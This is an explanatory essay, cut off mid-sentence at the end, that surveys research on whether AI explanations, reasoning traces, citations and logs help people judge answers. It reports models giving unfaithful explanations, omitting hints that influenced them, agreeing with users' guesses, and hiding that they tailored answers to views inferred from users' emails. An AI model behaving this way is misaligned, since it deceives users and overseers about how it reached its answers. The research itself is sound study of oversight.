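How many right answers users reject because of a warning depends on how well the confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the calibration example, 70 of the 100 answers are right. Suppose a warning makes users reject half of the answers it appears on, whether right or wrong.

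| Where the warning appears | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| On all 100 answers | 15 | 35 |
| On the 40 answers marked 40% | 12 | 8 |

Putting the warning on every answer loses more than two right answers for each wrong one it removes. Limiting it to the doubtful answers keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the loss. An assistant that marked every answer 85% couldn't pick out those 40 doubtful answers.

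Whether it's worth rejecting two right answers to avoid one wrong one also depends on the stakes. It may be worth it if a wrong answer could lead to a dangerous dose of a drug, but probably isn't for advice about a houseplant.

If users respond to a warning by checking the answer instead of rejecting it, they lose time but can keep the right answers. Naming the source of doubt would probably help them check. A patient who sees "85% confident" doesn't know what to check and may not even read it as a doubt. If the AI says "I'm not sure you're still on this plan", the patient can check that from memory.

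## Do an AI's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

Many assistants also give reasons for their answers. If the patient asks why the assistant said the plan covers 20 sessions, it might reply that it found the limit in the physiotherapy clause. The patient can check the clause, but they can't see whether the assistant got its answer from there.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning whether it convinces people or resembles how they would reason. An earlier paper, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), noted that people find language models' explanations convincing, although it is unclear whether these explanations describe what the model did.

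Suppose the patient asks, "I think I get 20 sessions, is that right?" The assistant agrees and links to a clause that does set a limit of 20. Its explanation is true and well sourced but unfaithful, because it would have agreed with a guess of 15 or 30 too and only looked for a clause afterwards. This does no harm at first, but it convinces the patient that the assistant reads plan documents carefully. The harm comes when the patient makes a wrong guess about dental cover and the assistant agrees again.

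*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a shortcut, which amounted to adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Both methods give 95, so checking the sum wouldn't have revealed the mismatch.

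A wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation, such as "I used the plan you mentioned last November," which would help the patient find the mistake.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can explain themselves reliably, because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer and has no separate record of how it produced the answer. Barez and colleagues add that a model makes many calculations in parallel, so a step-by-step explanation has to leave most of them out.

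### Testing explanations with hints

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace. To test whether it is faithful, they usually plant something that could influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

1. He gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer, such as B.
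2. He asked again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model switched to D, he counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those answers only, another AI model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

acknowledgment rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

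Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they ordered the answer options in the example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the next question too, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that this and similar biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

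Those models were not specially trained to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hints to test two models that were. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Young tested 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint.

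| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are the most similar to what comes up in everyday use. People often tell an assistant what they or their doctor thinks, and an assistant with memory may have access to its earlier answers to them.

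These rates are hard to compare across studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's, but his hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Judging the same traces by a second method raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. The higher rates in 2026 therefore don't show that models have become more faithful.

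### Preferences found in emails and notes

Assistants with access to someone's files can pick up hints that the person never typed. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on questions where people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They gave each model information about the user's views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is how an assistant looks up a file or an email. The information was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer the person's views.

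When the answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked the trace for a statement that the model was tailoring its answer. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the information came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They were also less common when the models had to infer the views. Some answers may have matched by chance, although the researchers counted only cases where the model hadn't taken a firm position when it didn't have the information.

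Asking the models to name their influences didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to give the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in disclosure between tools and user messages then narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing views from the user's message.

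An assistant that found the old health plan in an email might therefore use it without mentioning it in the trace. OpenAI's list of memory sources can be incomplete too, so the patient can't count on either the trace or the list to show that the assistant used the email.

### What hint tests can't show

A trace that leaves out a hint may still describe part of how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests often mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. They took traces that had failed a hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the model had been using the reasoning it wrote.

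They also had models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for less conspicuous hints. But someone using an assistant normally sees only one attempt. If it doesn't mention the professor's opinion, the user doesn't learn that the opinion influenced the answer, whether researchers call the trace incomplete or unfaithful.

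Barez and colleagues point out that even a high acknowledgment rate doesn't show that the rest of the trace mattered or that the model disclosed every other influence. The rate also covers only questions where a planted hint changed the answer, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of ordinary explanations are faithful.

Users can try a rough version of the test themselves. The patient could open a new chat and, without giving a guess, ask how many sessions the plan covers. A different answer would be a reason to suspect that the guess influenced the first one, though models sometimes give different answers to the same question.

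### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Other AI models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

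share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, the explanation would have cut errors by 30% (0.06/0.20). The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about how it decides, and are not just plausible guesses.

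However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

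Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the principle. The study also used AI models to make the predictions, and people might learn less from the same explanations.

Reading a model's full reasoning doesn't always show what it will decide. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), an AI model read another model's reasoning about whether to be honest or deceptive, with the decision removed, and tried to predict that decision. It was right about 97% of the time when the reasoning led to an honest recommendation, but only about 53% of the time when it led to a deceptive one, which is little better than chance.

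### Do citations show which sources mattered?

A list of citations can also be plausible without being faithful. Checking whether each source supports its claim doesn't show which sources influenced the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, estimate influence by removing one source at a time and having the model answer again. They score each source like this:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

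Each change ranges from 0 (nothing changed) to 1 (nothing in common). If the old and new answers contain 10 different words between them, share 6 of those words and cite the same sources, the score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.32. A source counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question.

The main example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents, correctly answered that both were American, and cited the two documents that the test lists as the right evidence. The citations therefore looked perfect, but removing documents suggested they were not.

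| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | 1 | 7 |
| Less influential | 1 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer. That influence is harmless here, but a page about the patient's old plan could influence an answer in the same way without being cited.

The example is weak evidence of how common this is. It covers one question and a small model, and the researchers didn't remove sources in their main run of 7,405 questions. The system was also limited to two citations, so most of the influential documents couldn't have appeared in the list. With the median as the cutoff, at least half the documents will normally count as influential.

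The method may also have mostly detected rewording, because removing almost any document changed nearly all the words. The scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the two "less influential" documents must have averaged more than 0.8.

Removing one source at a time can also miss real influences. If the plan document and an insurer's FAQ page both give the limit of 20, removing either one could leave the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to have any influence. Testing combinations of sources would help, but it would require generating the answer more times. Testing ten sources one by one already requires 11 answers, one with all the sources and one with each source removed.

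### What does a "thinking" display contain?

Some products show users what they call the model's "thinking". The label can refer to quite different things.

| Display | What produces it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | The model, before it answers | Influences the model didn't write down |
| Summary of the trace | Often another model | The same influences, plus anything the summary drops |
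| Log of searches and actions | Software, as each event happens | Why the model did something and what it used |

A full trace can reveal much more than the answer. Young searched the traces and final answers for words related to the hints, such as "professor", and found them in an average of about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A word search is a crude measure, but these results suggest that people who read only the answer will usually miss the hint.

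Full traces take a long time to read, however. In Young's test, a typical trace for a single multiple-choice question was about 800 to 3,800 tokens long, depending on the model, or very roughly 600 to 2,900 words. A summary is quicker to read but could easily drop a brief mention of a professor, though Young did not test summaries.

A trace can also make a right answer look wrong. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the perimeter of a triangle miscalculates one side as 16, then later uses the correct length of 13 without noting the change. A user who spotted the 16 might reject the correct answer.

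### Why a log is stronger evidence than a self-report

People also give reasons that don't match how they decided. But Barez and colleagues point out that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence. A log makes a similar check possible for an AI. For the insurance question, it might look like this:

- 9:14:02: searched saved memories for "health plan"
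- 9:14:03: opened the old plan's physiotherapy clause
- 9:14:05: sent the answer

If the assistant's explanation also lists a visit to the insurer's website, the patient can see that the log contains no such visit. The log also shows no search for a newer plan. Software records each event as it happens, so the log won't omit a search or include one that never happened, as long as the model can't edit it. Faizan and Alharthi's system keeps such a log of each request and the documents it returned, separate from the citations that the model writes.

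Law and colleagues' calculation panels work on the same principle, since they show steps that the software ran. But a search log shows only that the assistant opened the clause, and the model may not have used it. The log also covers only what the software records, so it may omit memories or instructions that the product adds to every question automatically.

Faizan and Alharthi warn that users may mistake a detailed record for proof that the answer is correct. In this example, every line of the log is accurate, but the answer is about the wrong plan.

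### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

Some researchers argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medical reasons. A doctor can still use those reasons to check the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. An assistant could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

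An AI's stated reasons help readers judge its answer only if they can check those reasons independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot a flaw in an explanation that a layperson finds convincing because of its technical terms. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with their own suggestion. Whether acting on one is safe depends on what the person wants to do. The patient needs only the clause to find out whether the plan covers 20 sessions, but they need to know how the assistant reached its answer if they want to predict what it will do next time or change a decision.

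Suppose an insurer's AI system refuses a patient's claim and gives the lack of a doctor's request as the reason. The plan does require one, so the stated reason is true and easy to check. But if the system refused the claim because it had the patient's old plan on file, the patient could get the doctor's request, apply again and be refused again.

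## Do explanations improve human decisions?

Most people who read an AI's explanation are deciding whether to accept an answer, such as "20 sessions a year", rather than contesting a refused claim. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help with that decision.

### What should researchers compare?

Researchers can measure how an explanation affects decisions by showing two randomly chosen groups the same AI recommendation and giving only one group the explanation. If that group makes better decisions, and the difference is too large to be chance, the explanation caused the improvement.

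Some studies instead compare people who get an explained AI recommendation with people who get no AI help. The invented example below uses questions about insurance.

| What people see | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The question only | 60% |
| The question and the AI's answer | 75% |
| The question, the AI's answer and an explanation | 76% |

The answer accounted for 15 of the 16 percentage points gained between the top and bottom rows. Researchers who compared only those two rows might attribute the whole gain to the explanation.

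*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose between two options for cases from real data. One group worked without AI, one saw the AI's predictions, and one saw the predictions with explanations. Seeing the predictions tended to help people decide, but adding explanations had no clear further benefit.

The AI's accuracy on its own also matters. If the AI in the example were right 80% of the time, people would do better to accept every answer than to read the explanations and decide for themselves. But the law or a company's rules may require a person to decide.

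### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest analysis to include all of these baselines. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it works like this:

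*g* = (average score with AI help − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If it were 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.64 would mean a gain of about 6.4 points.

| Experiments | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people or AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| With an explanation | 0.62 | −0.25 |
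| Without an explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| With the AI's confidence | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Without the AI's confidence | 0.66 | −0.29 |

People clearly did better with AI help than alone. The gain was 0.62 in the experiments with explanations, but it was just as large in the experiments without them, so the 0.62 alone is not evidence that explanations help.

The right-hand column is negative, so on average either the people or the AI would have done better alone. Explanations made no significant difference here either. Showing the AI's confidence looks slightly better than hiding it, but the difference was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence displays, and more on how people and AI divide the work.

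These rows compare different experiments, which is weaker evidence than a single experiment that randomly assigns explanations. For example, researchers may have added explanations more often when the task was hard. Results also varied widely between experiments, so some explanations could help and others do harm even if the average effect is near zero. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published.

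What did matter was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the included studies used the same interface for two quite different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
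| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. People who can barely recognize a fake review, for example, are also bad at judging whether the AI has recognized one.

### Other pooled analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that explaining the AI's recommendations had no additional effect. The evidence was limited at the time. The meta-analysis included 44 studies from only 9 papers, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field.

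*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about classification tasks, in which people sort cases into categories. People did better with AI that came with explanations, but the explanations weren't the main reason.

A later analysis of 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compares decisions made with explained AI to decisions made without any AI. Any gain would therefore include the effects of the AI's recommendation as well as its explanation.

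### Could feedback make explanations useful?

In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that this makes explanations look worse than they are, because people who learned the right answer after each case could work out which explanations to believe.

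They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included feedback of this kind. The table compares the performance of people using AI that gave explanations with that of whichever did better alone, people or the AI.

| Feedback after each case | Hedges' *g* | Plausible range | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

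When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback, but the evidence is tentative. The plausible range for the effect across the 24 results with feedback includes zero. No experiment randomly chose who got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

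They may be right, but users of everyday products rarely get feedback this quickly. The patient with the bad knee may not learn that the answer about physiotherapy was wrong until a bill arrives months later, and by then will probably have forgotten the explanation.

### Do the older results apply to language models?

Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended about seven months after ChatGPT came out, so their analysis provides little evidence about chat assistants. Of the 370 results, 107 came from experiments with fairly simple models and 65 from experiments in which researchers only simulated an AI.

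Explanations were also different then. Typically, a program calculated how much each input had contributed to a prediction. For a model that predicts whether a student will pass a class, the program might show that absences counted heavily against the student and study time counted slightly in their favor. A language model instead writes an argument in prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, point out that a language model can make this argument more or less persuasive regardless of how confident it is in the prediction.

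Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which users found a written story more convincing than the calculated explanation alone in 93% of cases. The stories also greatly improved people's understanding of how the model reasoned, but didn't change how often people agreed with the AI.

The tasks also differ. In over 90% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people picked an option or gave a number. Just 34 results involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Compared with the better of the two working alone, people and AI together did better on those tasks than on decisions. The older results may therefore have little bearing on an assistant that helps someone write a report. They are more relevant when a user has to accept or reject a claim. Experiments with language models have now tested several tasks of that kind.

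### Persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make predictions with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, using a table of facts about each student, such as absences and hours of study per week. The other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o was correct about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

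Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants couldn't answer until it had finished. After each of the 20 cases, they found out whether they had been right.

Neutral explanations raised reliance on the AI the most, and only they raised it by a statistically significant amount compared with showing the prediction alone. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and get fewer answers right. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off, and people took longest to answer after reading them.

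None of the explanations significantly changed average accuracy. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and in some cases the increase was larger for wrong ones.

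Thirty percent of participants were right more often than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% were with neutral explanations. The figures were 23% and 24% with the two persuasive kinds of explanation, though these differences could be due to chance.

This experiment is also evidence against the theory that feedback makes explanations useful, since participants got feedback after every case and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. But twenty cases may be too few to learn from, and the explanations added little information because GPT-4o wrote them from the same facts that participants could see in the table.

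### Explanations for tutors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the website Prolific. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They had first learned a standard by which good praise mentions something specific the student did, preferably their effort, and "good job" is weak.

GPT-4 labeled each piece of praise as effective or not, and the researchers set its accuracy at 80%. Participants worked with no AI, with the label alone, and with the label plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

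| What participants saw | Tutors' accuracy | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Label and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Accuracy was a little higher with explanations, but the researchers found no significant effect of either kind. A larger study might find a small benefit. Even the best group fell short of the 80% accuracy it would have reached by copying the AI.

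Written reasons significantly increased overreliance. Tutors accepted 66% of the wrong labels when they saw only the label and 75% when they also saw reasons. Highlighting didn't significantly affect overreliance.

Explanations also slowed participants down, from an average of 6 or 7 seconds on each piece of praise with the label alone to 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation. A school that used this tool to check thousands of comments would need more staff time for an uncertain gain.

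The tutors did worse than the other participants overall, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's correct labels. But they were no better than the others at the task without AI, so this result doesn't show that real experts misuse AI advice.

### Higher accuracy without catching more errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved final decisions. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. All participants had bought or evaluated a used car before, but none were dealers. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

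OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car. The researchers chose each person's 16 listings so that the advice was right for 12 of them. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, and some also saw separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the technical details alone.

| What came with the overall verdict | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy |
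|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Averaged over the groups with and without separate verdicts, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The formula for final accuracy shows how these figures combine:

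without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%

The gain of about 3 percentage points was only just statistically significant. It came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, and there is no sign they got better at catching its mistakes. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers would have scored 75%. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

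Mishra and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that had much the same result. With explanations that listed the most important inputs, people accepted more correct advice and overrode about as much wrong advice as before.

Showing the separate verdicts had a more troubling effect, because participants treated agreement between them as confirmation that the advice was right. Agreement gave them no information about this, since the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could agree because it had made the same mistake twice. When participants saw that the verdicts agreed, they accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8% without the verdicts) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Showing verdicts that disagreed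 changed almost nothing.

This experiment drew its wrong advice from only 16 listings, so a few unusual cars could have affected the results. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement between verdicts had no bearing on whether the AI was right. In a real product, though, disagreement might indicate that the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

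The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from two preregistered experiments with professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The experiments tested heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's prediction. All participants saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heat map.

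The first took place at a Siemens electronics factory, with all the available workers from one shift. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photos of products and reject the defective ones. They also had a photo of a faultless product to compare against, as they do in their normal work.

In the other, 113 US radiologists each looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether they could see a lung lesion, an abnormal area that may need treatment.

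Most products and X-rays may be fine, in which case someone who approved everything would seem accurate. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of problems caught + share of problem-free images cleared) / 2

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
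| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

Heat maps helped the factory workers find defects. Workers who had them missed 7% of the defects, compared with 18% for those who had only the score. Of the workers with heat maps, 73% did better than the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The radiologists improved too, but they didn't catch more lesions. The table implies that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with a heat map and 68% without:

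with heat maps: 2 × 83.8% − 90.4% = 77.2%

without heat maps: 2 × 79.1% − 90.4% = 67.8%

The only benefit was therefore fewer false alarms. A false alarm can worry patients and lead to more tests. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were cautious in both groups because missing a lesion is a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

The two groups of professionals also dealt with the AI's errors differently. The next table shows how an explanation changed people's responses in four tests. The figures for judging praise are for written reasons and combine the averages for Chen and colleagues' two groups.

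| Task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting electronics | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Finding lung lesions | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Judging car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Judging praise | 83.0% → 86.5% | 29.2% → 22.6% |

Only the factory workers got better at both accepting correct predictions and overriding wrong ones. The radiologists overrode fewer wrong predictions with heat maps than without, although Senoner and colleagues don't report whether that difference was statistically significant. In the other three tasks, people who saw explanations accepted more correct advice and more wrong advice, as did people in Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions.

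This can still improve decisions if the AI is right often enough. When people judged praise, written reasons raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points if the AI was right and lowered it by 6.6 if it was wrong. The reasons would therefore help overall if the AI was right more than 6.6/(3.5 + 6.6), or about 65%, of the time. The same calculation gives about 42% for the radiologists. These thresholds are rough because some of the differences used to calculate them may be due to chance.

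The factory workers may have done better because they could check the AI's claim. A heat map marked one spot on a circuit board, and the worker could compare it with the same spot in the photo of the faultless product. If the spots matched, the AI was probably wrong. Radiologists had no such photo, so although a colored area showed them where to look, they still had to judge whether the shadow there was a lesion. If the AI overlooked a lesion, the heat map might not have marked it, and the radiologist may have taken that as reassurance.

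A heat map also shows where a possible problem is, which the score doesn't. The experiments can't separate the benefit of knowing where to look from the benefit of knowing why the AI gave its score. An AI that circled the suspected defect without showing any of its reasoning might have helped the factory workers just as much.

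## When does added information help people catch errors?

The factory workers could check the AI because they had a photo of a faultless product to compare with the marked spot. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that an explanation's faithfulness matters much less when someone is making a single decision.

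### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Their main example is a maze. If an AI answers only that there is a way through, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the answer. If the AI also draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Solving a large maze may require trying every path, but the time to check a route depends only on its length.

With a heat map on a lung scan, by contrast, the doctor still has to decide whether the marked area is a tumor. The heat map can reveal an error if it marks something outside the lung, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. An AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks credible, so there is no obvious flaw. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject a correct diagnosis.

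The same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If a trusted source says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, readers can confirm his birthplace from that highlighted sentence alone. They can't tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. The patient's question about physiotherapy is more like the birthplace question, as long as the highlighted clause comes from the right plan and includes the referral rule.

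Some checks work in only one direction. If the AI's route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the route to one doesn't help much, but Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each would.

They applied their theory to 29 published tests of explanations. The table shows how often people and AI together did better than either alone.

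| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Tests | Together better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people and AI also did better together when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out, which makes it easier for a theory to fit. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists came later, so they are a fairer test. Heat maps helped the factory workers, but not the radiologists, catch more of the AI's errors, which fits the theory.

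Even a perfect check tells people only that an answer is wrong, and they still have to find the right one. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy when working alone, then:

final accuracy with perfect checking = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time working alone would reach 82% with this AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same two people would reach 98% and 95%. These figures assume that the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest.

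### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by checking. If so, overreliance is partly a choice, not just a bias. People would then overrely less when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem, or when a right answer is worth more to them.

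The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was the route to the exit it suggested, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on a small or medium maze | No clear difference |
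| Drew the route on a large maze | Fell |
| Wrote the route as "left, up, right" instead of drawing it | Rose in medium and large mazes |
| Colored the route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0% in a group of 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

The written directions contained the same information as the drawn route but worked no better than no explanation. Following them square by square takes a lot of effort. On large mazes, the drawn route also improved people's final accuracy.

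In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less to see an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one.

Explanations may have had so little effect on average because checking them can take as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal. The AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, and checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate.

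However, real AI explanations are rarely as reliable as those for the mazes, which always showed a valid route when the suggestion was right and a visible violation when it was wrong. Participants also did practice mazes and found out after each one whether they were right, which may have taught them to look for crossed walls.

### When is a check worth the time?

The cost-benefit account suggests a simple rule. A user should check an answer when:

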